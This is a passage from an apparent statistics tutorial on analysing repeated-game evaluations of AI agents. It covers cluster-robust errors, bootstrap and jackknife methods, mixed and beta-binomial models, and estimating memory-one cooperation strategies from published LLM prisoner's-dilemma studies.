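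An interaction is an effect of one factor that depends on another, and a regression can estimate and test it directly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played rock-paper-scissors in blocks of 40 rounds against computer opponents with three levels of sophistication. With each step up in the opponent's level, the average payoff per round fell by 0.03 points for people and 0.23 for DeepSeek but rose by 0.06 for GPT-5. The regression had about 2,200 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to one observation per block rather than one for each of the nearly 90,000 rounds.

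### Logistic regression

A straight-line model of a probability can predict values below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by modelling the logarithm of the odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Write logit(p) for the log odds, pᵢₜ for the probability of a defection in round t of match i, and Bᵢ for a variable that is 1 if version B played match i and 0 if version A did. The simplest model of the running example is

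logit(pᵢₜ) = β₀ + β₁Bᵢ.

Version A defected in 22 rounds and cooperated in 178, and version B defected in 62 and cooperated in 138. The odds ratio is (62/138)/(22/178), or 3.6, and β₁ is its logarithm, 1.29. The evaluator can add β₂t for a trend over rounds, β₃Bᵢt for a trend that differs between the versions, and one term for each prompt or opponent.

Standard software reports a standard error of 0.27 for β₁ and a 95% interval from 2.1 to 6.2 for the odds ratio. This is the round-level analysis in another form, because ordinary logistic regression assumes that the rounds are independent given the predictors.

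### Cluster-robust standard errors

An analyst can keep the estimate of 3.6 and replace only its standard error with a cluster-robust one, which allows any pattern of dependence within a match but assumes that matches are independent of each other. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, trace its use in nonlinear models such as this one to Liang and Zeger (1986).

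The calculation starts from the residuals, the differences between the actual choices (1 or 0) and the fitted probabilities. Within each match, the analyst multiplies every round's residual by that round's predictors and adds up the results:

sᵢ = Σₜ (yᵢₜ − p̂ᵢₜ)xᵢₜ.

If the rounds were independent, positive and negative residuals would partly cancel. If a whole match went badly, they all have the same sign and the total is large. The estimated variance of the coefficients is then

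V̂ = M/(M − 1) × A⁻¹ (Σᵢ sᵢsᵢ′) A⁻¹,

where M is the total number of matches and A = ΣᵢΣₜ p̂ᵢₜ(1 − p̂ᵢₜ)xᵢₜxᵢₜ′ measures how much information the rounds would carry if they were independent. Statisticians call this a sandwich formula, with A⁻¹ as the bread and the sum over matches as the filling.

In the running example, clustering by match raises the standard error of β₁ from 0.27 to 1.11. The fitted number of defections is 2.2 in each of version A's matches, but match 8 had 18. The square of that match's residual total, 15.8, makes up 89% of version A's contribution to the middle term of the sandwich estimator. β₁ divided by its standard error is 1.17, close to the 1.16 from Welch's test, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.36 to 37.

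For an average with no predictors, the sandwich estimator reduces to the ordinary variance plus a term that sums the products of residuals for every pair of observations in the same group. Miller applied this formula to three question-and-answer benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 1.1 times the ordinary one for a benchmark with about three questions per passage, and 3.05 times for a benchmark with about sixteen.

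The size of the correction also depends on the predictor. Cameron and Miller give an approximate factor by which the ordinary variance should grow,

1 + ρₓρᵤ(m − 1),

where m is the number of rounds per match, ρᵤ is the correlation between errors in the same match and ρₓ is the same correlation for the predictor. The model version never changes during a match, so ρₓ is 1 and the factor is the full design effect. Even a small ρᵤ can matter then. In an earnings regression that Cameron and Miller describe, the errors of people in the same US state had a correlation of only 0.032, but each state had about 387 people, and the standard error for a state-level predictor had to be 3.7 times as large.

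When matches have equal length, the round number takes the same values in every match, so ρₓ equals −1/(m − 1) and the factor equals 1 − ρᵤ. Ordinary standard errors for a trend over rounds would then be too large, because comparing early and late rounds of the same match removes whatever stays constant within that match. This holds only if all pairs of rounds are equally correlated.

### Too few matches

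The residuals of a single match give very little information about how its rounds depend on each other, so the sandwich formula works only by averaging over many matches. With few matches, it gives standard errors that are too small, partly because the fitted model follows the data too closely, which makes the residuals smaller than the true errors.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, measured the problem in simulations where the true effect was known. One design resembles a comparison of model versions, with ten groups of 30 observations and a predictor that is constant within each group. A test at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis 77% of the time when it ignored the groups, and 18% of the time when it used cluster-robust errors and the usual cut-off of 1.96. Unequal group sizes also raised the rate of false rejections.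 When the predictor varied within groups, the rate was about 12% for ten equal groups and 18% when half had 10 observations and half had 50. Matches with random endings can easily differ that much in length.

No number of matches is clearly enough. Cameron and Miller put the threshold for "few" groups (here, matches) anywhere from 20 to 50 if the groups are of equal size, and higher if they aren't. They recommend using at least the factor M/(M − 1) and critical values from a t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. For the twenty matches of the running example, the critical value is 2.09 instead of 1.96, and the interval from 0.36 to 37 already uses it. According to *LOGITJACK*, by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, the statistics program Stata by default bases the degrees of freedom for logistic regression on the number of observations rather than matches, which usually produces too many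 false positives.

A more thorough remedy is the cluster jackknife, which deletes one match at a time, refits the model and calculates the standard error from how much the estimates change. In the running example, deleting match 8 raises the odds ratio from 3.6 to about 20, because version A's defection rate falls from 11% to 2%. The jackknife standard error of β₁ is therefore 1.84, two thirds larger than the sandwich estimate. The jackknife standard error of the difference in rates is 0.177, close to the 0.172 from Welch's test. Odds ratios become unstable when either rate is close to zero, so an evaluator of rare betrayals should also report the difference in rates.

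The wild cluster bootstrap performed best in Cameron, Gelbach and Miller's simulations. In the design with ten groups and a constant predictor, it rejected the true hypothesis 4.5% of the time. For a linear regression it works as follows:

1. Fit the model with the effect under test fixed at zero, and keep the residuals.
2. For each match, toss a coin. On heads, keep all the match's residuals as they are, and on tails, reverse all their signs.
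3. Add these residuals to the fitted values to create new data, refit the full model, and divide the estimated effect by its cluster-robust standard error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a ratio at least as far from zero as the original one.

Reversing a whole match at once preserves the dependence between its rounds. A linear regression of the running example gives a p-value of about 0.26, similar to those from the other match-level tests. The method is limited when there are very few matches, because five matches allow only 16 different ratios, ignoring signs. Cameron and Miller recommend replacing the coin toss with a random choice among six multipliers when there are fewer than ten groups.

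Reversed residuals don't give outcomes of 0 or 1, so the method doesn't work unchanged for logistic regression. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference for Logistic Regression Models*, solve this by reversing the totals sᵢ and using a linear approximation instead of refitting the model. In their simulations, the usual sandwich standard errors for logistic regression could be very unreliable, and the jackknife and bootstrap versions were much more reliable.

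### Estimating equations

Ordinary logistic regression ignores dependence when it estimates the coefficients, even if the analyst corrects the standard errors afterwards. Generalised estimating equations, also from Liang and Zeger's 1986 work, use a guess about the dependence in the estimation itself. This guess is the working correlation. The most common choices are independence, an equal correlation between all rounds of a match (called exchangeable), and a correlation that fades with distance. The estimates solve

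Σᵢ Dᵢ′Vᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ − μᵢ) = 0,

where yᵢ holds the choices of match i, μᵢ holds their predicted probabilities, Dᵢ describes how these probabilities change with the coefficients, and Vᵢ combines the working correlation with the variance of each choice. The standard errors come from a sandwich formula, so they remain valid with enough matches even if the guess is wrong. A good guess makes the estimates more precise.

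For the running example, independence and an exchangeable correlation both give an odds ratio of 3.6, because all matches have 20 rounds. When matches differ in length, the choice of working correlation can change what the analysis estimates. In the earlier example of one match with 5 rounds of constant defection and another with 45 rounds of cooperation, independence weights every round equally and gives a defection rate of 10%. An exchangeable correlation gives a match of n rounds the weight n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.86, the two weights are 1.13 and 1.16, and the estimated rate is 49%, close to the 50% from weighting the matches equally. The evaluator should therefore decide how to weight matches first, then choose a working correlation consistent with that weighting.

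Predictors that depend on earlier choices cause a more serious problem. Any working correlation other than independence combines the residual of one round with the predictors of other rounds in the match. This is harmless if those predictors are unrelated to the residual. In a repeated game, however, a defection in round 3 can change the partner's move in round 4, which may be a predictor for round 5.

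Suppose an agent defects with probability 90% in every round of half its matches and 10% in every round of the rest, while its partner copies the agent's previous move. The agent then defects 82% of the time after the partner has defected and 18% of the time after it has cooperated. With independence as the working correlation, a regression on the partner's last move correctly finds this difference of 64 percentage points. With an exchangeable correlation and 20-round matches, a linear version of the same regression puts the difference close to zero. Independence with cluster-robust errors is the safer choice for such predictors, though it describes an association and doesn't show that the agent reacts to its partner. (Here it doesn't react at all.)

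### A mixed model

Cluster-robust methods correct for differences between matches without describing them. A mixed model includes these differences as terms in the equation:

logit(pᵢₜ) = β₀ + β₁Bᵢ + β₂t + uᵢ + vₖ + wₗ.

Here uᵢ is the effect of match i, vₖ the effect of its prompt wording k, and wₗ the effect of its opponent l. The model treats each kind of effect as random draws from its own normal distribution with mean zero, and fitting the model estimates the three standard deviations. The coefficients β are fixed effects. The u, v and w are random effects, called random intercepts here because they shift the log odds by the same amount throughout a match. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* recommends this kind of model to military testers. The systems they test perform better on some days than on others, and the model lets them draw conclusions that extend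 beyond the days of the test.

Whether an effect should be random depends on the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw. Ten prompt wordings can represent a larger set of reasonable wordings, and the standard deviation of vₖ measures how much the effect of wording varies across that set. Two or three opponent strategies, such as tit for tat and always defect, are usually better modeled as fixed effects, because they don't represent a larger set and a standard deviation estimated from so few values is very imprecise.

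The model also improves estimates for single prompts through partial pooling, which moves each prompt's result towards the overall average, and moves it further when the prompt has less data. The arithmetic is easiest with rates. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 20 percentage points between wordings and 30 between matches under one wording. With four matches, a wording's own average gets a weight of

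20²/(20² + 30²/4) = 0.64.

If that wording has a defection rate of 70% and the overall average is 40%, the partially pooled estimate is 40 + 0.64 × 30, or about 59%. With 100 matches, the weight would be 0.98 instead of 0.64, and the estimate would be 69%. Partial pooling is useful when an evaluator looks for the worst of many prompts, because the most extreme result is usually partly luck when each prompt is tested in only a few matches.

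A random intercept for prompts assumes that each wording shifts the log odds equally for both versions. This assumption can be badly wrong, since the persona formats that Ye and colleagues compared affected some models far more than others. A random slope relaxes it by replacing β₁ with β₁ + bₖ, where bₖ is the additional difference between the versions under wording k. If this difference varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error with ten wordings is at least 15/√10, or about 4.7 points, however many matches the evaluator runs. A model without the random slope would omit this uncertainty.

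### What a match intercept misses

A random intercept for each match makes every pair of rounds in that match equally correlated, however far apart they are. It therefore describes dependence well when it persists throughout the match, but not when it weakens as rounds get further apart.

Whether a model with only a match intercept gives accurate standard errors depends on the comparison. In the earlier example of 20-round matches with fading dependence, the correlation was 0.8 between adjacent rounds and 0.317 on average. The model would estimate a single correlation of roughly that average. Its standard error for a difference between versions would be about right, because the average correlation determines how much match rates vary. But its standard error for a change from the first half of the match to the second would be about 2.4 times too small, compared with 2.0 times if the dependence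 were ignored altogether. The intercept makes this error worse because the model assumes that comparing rounds within a match removes all of the dependence, when much of it remains.

An analyst can add a random slope for the round number, let the errors of nearby rounds correlate, or include earlier choices as predictors, though this last option raises its own problems. Cluster-robust standard errors are also a useful check on mixed models. If they differ greatly from the model-based standard errors, the dependence is probably misspecified.

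### Two meanings of an odds ratio

The coefficient β₁ has a different meaning in a mixed model than in an ordinary logistic regression or in estimating equations. In the mixed model, exp(β₁) is the factor by which the odds change between conditions for a given match, with its random effects held constant. In the other two methods, exp(β₁) is the ratio of the odds calculated from the average rate in each condition.

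For example, suppose the match effects have a standard deviation of σ = 2 on the log-odds scale, and replacing version A with version B multiplies the odds of defection within any match by 4. In a match with a random effect of zero, the probability of defection rises from 12% to 35%. But in many matches the random effect is far from zero, and the probability is already so close to 0 or 1 that multiplying the odds by 4 barely changes it. Averaged over all matches, the defection rate rises from about 22% to 41%, an odds ratio of only about 2.4.

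A simple approximation converts one into the other. The logistic curve is close to a normal distribution function with its argument multiplied by 0.588, and averaging that function over normal random effects gives the same kind of curve with a flatter slope. Since 0.588² is 0.346, the coefficient for the average rates is approximately

β₁/√(1 + 0.346σ²).

With σ = 2, the divisor is 1.54. Dividing log 4 by it gives an odds ratio of 2.45, close to the exact 2.4.

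Both odds ratios are correct for different questions, but a reader can easily mistake the within-match ratio for a measure of how often the agents defect overall. The gap between the two ratios grows with σ. If σ were 5, an average odds ratio of 3.6 would correspond to a within-match ratio of about 55. The clearest way to report a mixed model is to calculate each version's average defection rate over the full distribution of random effects and give the difference in percentage points. Setting the random effects to zero instead gives the defection rate in a typical match, which in this example was 12%, compared with an average of 22%.

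### Matches with only one kind of choice

When most matches are nearly all cooperation or nearly all defection, a normal distribution describes the match effects poorly. The twenty matches in the running example have an average defection rate of 21%. With that average and σ = 5, a normal random effect predicts that about four matches would have between 3 and 17 defections, but none does. Raising σ to 10 lowers the prediction to about two, but the within-match odds ratio corresponding to the observed odds ratio of 3.6 would then exceed 2,000, which would not help an evaluator compare the versions.

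A beta-binomial model works directly with the number of defections in each match. It gives every match its own probability of defection, drawn from a beta distribution, which can have most of its weight near 0 and 1. If μ is the average probability, the number of defections in a match of m rounds has variance

mμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

the binomial variance multiplied by the design effect. With μ = 0.21 and ρ = 0.86, the model predicts about two matches with 3 to 17 defections. That is similar to the normal model with σ = 10, but here a regression for μ gives an odds ratio for the average rates directly. The disadvantage is that the standard version uses only totals, so it can't include predictors that change during a match.

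In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek applied this model outside games, to AI benchmarks. Repeated runs of AI agents on the same tasks often vary more than binomial sampling predicts. Adding beta-binomial variation to a model of task difficulty and agent ability greatly improved its fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of agent tasks. The agents' rankings hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

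A mixture model assumes that some matches collapse and the rest don't, and estimates the share that collapse and the defection rate in each group. In the running example, it would attribute the difference between the versions to collapses in roughly 10% of A's matches and 30% of B's, with a defection rate of about 2% in the other matches. These estimates are close to what an evaluator wants to know, but with only four collapses, the shares are as uncertain as in a simple count of matches.

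Too little variation causes the opposite problem. Sohail and colleagues also had models play 150 rounds of an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work and an employer chooses whether to inspect. Under the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in 1.4% of rounds, compared with 34% for people, and changed its choice between rounds 0.4% of the time, compared with 46% for people. Copies of one model given the same prompt differed so little that Sohail and colleagues considered the relations between individual strategy and performance interpretable only for people. With data like these, a mixed model may estimate the variation between agents as zero.

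If a version never defects, its estimated log odds of defection are minus infinity. Software then typically reports an enormous coefficient and standard error, or warns that the calculation did not converge. A Bayesian analysis avoids this by combining the data with a prior, a distribution describing which values were plausible beforehand. The resulting posterior distribution gives a finite interval.

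The prior matters most when the data contain no events. Suppose that none of ten matches contains a defection. If every value for the share of matches with a defection was equally plausible before the experiment, the posterior gives a 95% probability that the share is below 24%. With a prior that has a mean of 10% and the weight of ten imaginary matches, the limit is about 15%. Part of the apparent reassurance comes from the prior, so an evaluator making a safety claim should show the result under several reasonable priors.

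### Tests on AI benchmarks

Two government institutes have recently recommended mixed models for AI evaluations, and both tested them on benchmarks. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues analysed simulated data and the answers of 22 language models to three benchmarks. They separate a model's accuracy on a benchmark's exact questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, a distinction much like the one between a fixed prompt and prompts in general. Some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the exact questions but not on all similar questions.

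Mixed models gave about the same estimates of accuracy on similar questions as simple averages did, with narrower confidence intervals. The added precision depends on the mixed model's assumptions being close to true. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary, also describes what the estimated variances can show. The tested models averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. They tended to get the same table questions right or wrong each time, but were less consistent across attempts at the same argument question. In a repeated game, the same method could separate a model that behaves differently under different prompts from one whose matches vary under a single prompt.

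Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian framework, to fit a mixed model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Estimated accuracy was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The mixed model's estimate of overall performance was halfway between the two domains, while a simple average over all questions was much closer to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. When they compared Claude with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, GPT-4o did better on the same two in both the mixed model and ordinary t-tests.

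Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional error bars are too narrow, but in their graphs they compare their own 95% intervals with conventional bars of a single standard error. Ordinary 95% intervals for the same numbers of questions are 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost identical to theirs. These two examples show that the method works and weights the domains sensibly, but they give little evidence that it measures uncertainty better when data are plentiful.

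The framework's examples use a prior for the variation between groups that would be risky in a repeated game. It puts 95% of its weight on standard deviations below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. For matches with a defection rate near 20%, a standard deviation of 0.2 corresponds to a design effect of only about 1.1 over 20 rounds. An evaluator who used this prior for match effects would be assuming from the start that rounds within a match are nearly independent, and a small experiment might not contain enough evidence to outweigh that assumption.

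The framework also treats two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely within the other's. In the running example, the ordinary 95% intervals, cut off at zero, are 0% to 31% for version A and 0% to 64% for version B. The versions would be equivalent under this rule, although ten matches each are too few to rule out a difference of 57 points. Claiming equivalence requires a narrow interval for the difference itself.

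Neither study tested a situation like a repeated game. Unlike the rounds of a match, repeated answers to a benchmark question can be independent once the analysis accounts for the question's difficulty, because the question stays the same whatever the model answered before. The two studies support using mixed models for prompts, opponents and other groups that exist before a match begins, but they don't show that a random intercept can represent the dependence between rounds within a match.

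### Which method to use

| Question | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Do two conditions differ in average defection rate, with equal match lengths and no other factors? | Comparison of match rates | Needs enough matches, not just enough rounds |
| Do they differ after adjusting for round, prompt or opponent? | Logistic regression with cluster-robust errors | With fewer than about 50 matches, add a jackknife or wild cluster bootstrap |
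| Can a model of the dependence make the average comparison more precise? | Generalised estimating equations | The working correlation can change how matches count; use independence if predictors include earlier moves |
| How much do matches, prompts and opponents vary, and how would the odds change within a given match? | Logistic mixed model | Its odds ratio is larger than the one for average rates, and a match intercept doesn't capture fading dependence |
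| How does the average rate differ when most matches are nearly all cooperation or all defection? | Beta-binomial model | The standard version can't include predictors that change during a match |
| How often does cooperation collapse? | Mixture model, or a count of collapsed matches | A few collapses give a very uncertain share |
| What rates are plausible when a condition has no defections at all? | Bayesian model, or an exact interval for the share of matches | The Bayesian result depends heavily on the prior |

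## Estimating how an agent responds to the previous round

To tell unprovoked defection from retaliation, an evaluator can estimate how often an agent cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round.

### Memory-one strategies

A memory-one strategy is a rule whose choice depends only on both players' choices in the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe it completely, one for the opening move and one for each of the four outcomes that the previous round can have. Both players may have cooperated, or both may have defected. The agent may have been exploited, meaning that it cooperated while its partner defected, or it may have exploited its partner by doing the reverse. Some well-known strategies look like this:

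| Strategy | Opening move | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |

Tit for tat copies its partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs, and otherwise switches. The two strategies differ only after defecting against a partner who cooperated and after mutual defection, and cooperative players seldom reach either state. An evaluator could therefore watch hundreds of cooperative rounds without learning which strategy an agent follows.

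*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) separates memory strategies, which use both players' past moves, from reactive strategies, which use only the opponent's. Tit for tat is a reactive strategy, and win-stay, lose-shift is a memory strategy. Either kind can look back more than one round. A memory strategy that looks back two rounds needs 21 probabilities: one for round one, four for round two and sixteen for later rounds.

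### Counting what follows each outcome

The four probabilities that depend on the previous round are transition probabilities. To estimate them, the evaluator sorts all choices after the first round by the outcome that came before. Write n for the number of times the agent faced a given outcome, c for the number of times it then cooperated, and p for the true probability. The probability of those choices is

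pᶜ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ.

The probability of the whole data set contains one such factor for each outcome, and each p appears in only one of them, so the evaluator can maximise them separately. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives c/p = (n − c)/(1 − p), and therefore

p̂ = c/n, with standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

This is the formula for independent observations, despite the warnings against it in earlier sections. It holds here on the assumption that the agent follows the same memory-one strategy in every match. After a given outcome, the agent then cooperates with the same probability, whatever happened earlier. Its choices after that outcome therefore behave like tosses of one coin, even though adjacent rounds are dependent. Chen (2026), in *Inference on Markov Chain*, uses this idea to prove the result for a first-order Markov chain, whose next state depends only on its present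 one.

*Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (Anderson and Goodman, 1957) derives the estimates and their errors for repeated observations of a chain, which correspond to many matches. *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains* (Billingsley, 1961) surveys the theory for one long sequence, which corresponds to a single long match. Such a match contains only one opening move, which isn't enough to estimate how often the agent opens with cooperation. And if the agent plays grim trigger, the match provides no more rounds of mutual cooperation after the first defection, however long it runs.

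### Rare outcomes

These estimates require the order of the moves, but the running example records only the number of defections per match. Suppose instead that an agent plays 20 matches of 21 rounds, which gives 400 choices made after a previous round. The numbers are again invented, and the intervals are Wilson intervals that assume the agent uses the same memory-one strategy in every match.

| Previous round | Times faced | Then cooperated | Rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
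|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 300 | 285 | 95% | 1.3 points | 92% to 97% |
| Agent was exploited | 20 | 8 | 40% | 11.0 points | 22% to 61% |
| Agent exploited its partner | 18 | 9 | 50% | 11.8 points | 29% to 71% |
| Mutual defection | 62 | 6 | 10% | 3.8 points | 5% to 20% |

The precision of each rate depends on how often the agent faced that outcome, so 400 choices can give a precise estimate of cooperation between friendly players but a very imprecise one of forgiveness. The agent might forgive one exploitation in five or three in five. Reducing the standard error of the forgiveness rate to 5 percentage points would take about 96 exploitations, which at one per match means 96 matches instead of 20.

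Even these intervals are too narrow if a few matches supply most of the rare occasions. Suppose the agent was exploited in only three matches, and cooperated after 7 of 7 occasions in the first (100%), 1 of 7 in the second (14%) and 0 of 6 in the third (0%). The total is still 8 out of 20, but a cluster-robust calculation gives a standard error of 32 points instead of 11. With three matches the critical value is 4.3, and the interval covers every rate from 0% to 100%.

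To bootstrap the table by match, the analyst records how often the agent faced each of the four outcomes in each match and how often it then cooperated, which gives eight counts per match. In each redraw, the analyst adds up these counts over the chosen matches, then divides the total number of cooperations after each outcome by the total number of times the agent faced it.

When only three of twenty matches are informative, the bootstrap shows how little evidence there is. About 4% of redrawn data sets contain none of the three, so the rate after exploitation is 0/0, which is undefined. In another 25%, every occasion comes from a single match, and the estimate is 100%, 14% or 0%, depending on the match. Software may silently drop the undefined cases, so the evaluator should report how many there were and how many matches contributed to each rate.

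### Zero counts

If an agent cooperates on none of six occasions, its estimated cooperation rate is 0% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, but an exact interval runs from 0% to 46%. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament, GPT-4o-mini cooperated in one of six decisions after exploitation, a rate of 16.7% with an exact interval from 0.4% to 64%.

Smoothing adds imaginary observations to the counts. Chen derives it from a Dirichlet prior, which for two options is a beta distribution. Adding one cooperation and one defection to every row changes 0 out of 6 to 1 out of 8, or 12.5%, and 0 out of 60 to 1 out of 62, or 1.6%. A row with no observations gets an estimate of 50%, although the data contain no information about how the agent responds to that outcome, so the evaluator should mark the row as unobserved.

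Smoothing matters most when an evaluator uses the estimates to simulate longer play. If the estimated chance of cooperating again after mutual defection is zero, the simulated agent never stops defecting. If it is 12.5%, the agent stops after eight rounds on average. Six observations are too few to distinguish these two cases, so a simulation should use a range of plausible values.

### Asking a model about each outcome directly

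An evaluator doesn't have to wait for a rare outcome to occur, because a prompt can simply state that it has. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described a prisoner's dilemma to each model without naming it and called the options L and R. They asked for the opening move 50 times, then for the next move 50 times after each of the four outcomes. The models cooperated this many times out of 50:

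| Model | Opening move | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so ordinary play between them would have revealed almost none of the differences in their strategies. When Pal and colleagues had the models play each other and told them the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. Claude's answers to the direct questions matched Forgiver, and GPT-4o's matched grim trigger. Gemini's were close to win-stay, lose-shift, and GPT-5's were between that and Forgiver.

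The paper describes Llama's strategy as a version of generous tit for tat. That strategy cooperates equally often after being exploited and after mutual defection, but Llama cooperated 13 times in the first case and 28 in the second. If the calls were independent, this difference is about 3.2 standard errors, so the description is only approximate.

Even if the calls are independent, the true rate behind a count of 50 out of 50 could be as low as 93%, and cooperation would then break down after about 14 rounds on average. This uncertainty affects Pal and colleagues' classification of strategies as Nash equilibria, against which no opponent earns more than the strategy earns against itself. As they note, such strategies make up a vanishingly small part of all memory-one strategies, so a tiny change in one probability can move an agent out of the class. They also set the temperature to zero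 for four of the models, and repeated calls at that setting are little evidence of how much the models vary in normal use.

The five probabilities depend on the prompt as well as the model, so each set describes a model under one prompt. The original prompt said only that the game had several rounds. Adding a sentence that gave the game a 1% chance of ending after each round barely changed the incentives, but GPT-5 then cooperated 43 times after exploiting its partner, up from 27. Llama had cooperated 13 times after being exploited and 28 times after mutual defection, but with the new sentence it never cooperated in either case. Telling the models to maximise their own points made Claude defect every time, even after mutual cooperation.

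Pal and colleagues argue that conditional rates from actual play, like those of Payne and Alloui-Cros, are not strictly strategies, because the models saw up to 20 earlier rounds when they chose. The objection is fair, but their own method shows the model only one round, which forces it to play a memory-one strategy even if it would use more history when available. Prompting the model with one round is suitable for comparing it with game theory. To predict behaviour in deployment, an evaluator needs matches that give the agent the history it will actually see.

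### Scripted and random opponents

In real matches, the choice of opponent limits which outcomes can occur. If the opponent always cooperates, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and the agent exploiting the opponent. If it always defects, the only possible outcomes are mutual defection and the opponent exploiting the agent. Tit for tat is a poor choice for studying a cooperative agent because the two will cooperate for the whole match.

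A random opponent usually spreads the outcomes more evenly. If the invented agent played an opponent that defected with probability one half in every round, it would be exploited in about 24% of rounds. Its 400 choices would include about 96 after exploitation instead of 20, and the standard error of the forgiveness rate would fall from 11 to 5 percentage points without extra matches.

This estimate works only if the agent keeps cooperating some of the time. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters played 50 matches against each of five scripted opponents. Against the random opponent, its probability of defecting by the end of its reasoning averaged 87%. It would therefore be exploited, cooperating while its opponent defects, in only about 6 or 7 rounds out of 100.

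The agent may also treat an erratic partner differently from a reliable one that defects once. A compromise is a partner that plays tit for tat but defects at random in, say, 10% of rounds, so that most of its defections follow a run of cooperation. No partner can force the agent to betray it, so to study what the agent does after its own betrayals, the evaluator may have to write them into the history, as Pal and colleagues did for a single round.

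If the agent plays several opponents, the evaluator should report a separate table for each, because a pooled table depends on the mix of opponents as much as on the agent.

### Conditioning only on the partner's move

Many studies report just two rates, cooperation after the partner cooperated and cooperation after the partner defected. For the invented agent, the second rate is (8 + 6)/(20 + 62), or 17%. It combines a 40% rate after being exploited with a 10% rate after mutual defection, and is closer to 10% because mutual defection was more common. If the agent had been exploited 62 times and mutual defection had occurred 20 times, the same strategy would give a rate of 33%. Two agents may therefore differ in "forgiveness" because of how often each had itself defected in the previous round.

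Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, computed the two rates for 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 83.6% and 0.3%. Affonso classifies Claude Opus 4.6 as a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Flash as a grudge-holder. Their rates after defection differ by about 4 percentage points. Because the rates pool rounds over many opponents and several games, whether that gap reflects a different strategy depends on the mix of outcomes and the number of matches.

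Results for Llama 3.3 70B, which Pal and colleagues also tested, show how much the set-up matters. In Affonso's data, the model cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent defected, so it seemed to reward defection. In the direct questions, it cooperated 50 times out of 50 after mutual cooperation and 49 out of 50 after it had defected against a cooperating partner. Affonso's 14.3% combines these two outcomes, but this can't explain the conflict, because any average of 100% and 98% is at least 98%. The experiments differed in many other ways. Affonso used a temperature of 1, announced the number of rounds and showed the full history. The ten games in his cooperation category also included public goods games and a game about avoiding a crowded bar.

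*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same two-way split to compare six models in four social dilemmas. In the repeated version of each game, players kept the same partner, saw the last three rounds and continued with probability 0.8. A match therefore had an average of four choices that followed a previous round, and three matches per pairing gave about twelve. That is far too few to fill in a table of four outcomes for each pair, so *CoopEval* bases its conclusions on combined results.

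Models reportedly defected 80% to 100% of the time against a co-player that had defected in the previous round. This was in a different version of the game, in which players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's record. The co-player's earlier defection had usually harmed someone else, so the figure measures how the models treat partners with a bad reputation, not how they retaliate against a partner who defected against them.

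In each round of *CoopEval*, a model gave a probability for every action, and the program then drew the action. An evaluator can estimate conditional rates by averaging these probabilities instead of counting the drawn actions. This removes the randomness of the draw, so the estimates are more precise than the same number of drawn actions would give. If a model always gave an action a 60% probability after being exploited, a single occasion would be enough to measure that rate. Averaging the probabilities does not reduce the uncertainty from differences between matches.

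### Testing for longer memory

Data can contradict the memory-one assumption. Pal and colleagues repeated their questions with two past rounds in the prompt. Claude had always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but now it defected if it had been exploited in the round before that. Gemini cooperated after mutual defection 21 times out of 50 in the original experiment, but only 4 times when the prompt described the same outcome as the first round of the game. Its response apparently depended on the round number or the wording as well as the outcome.

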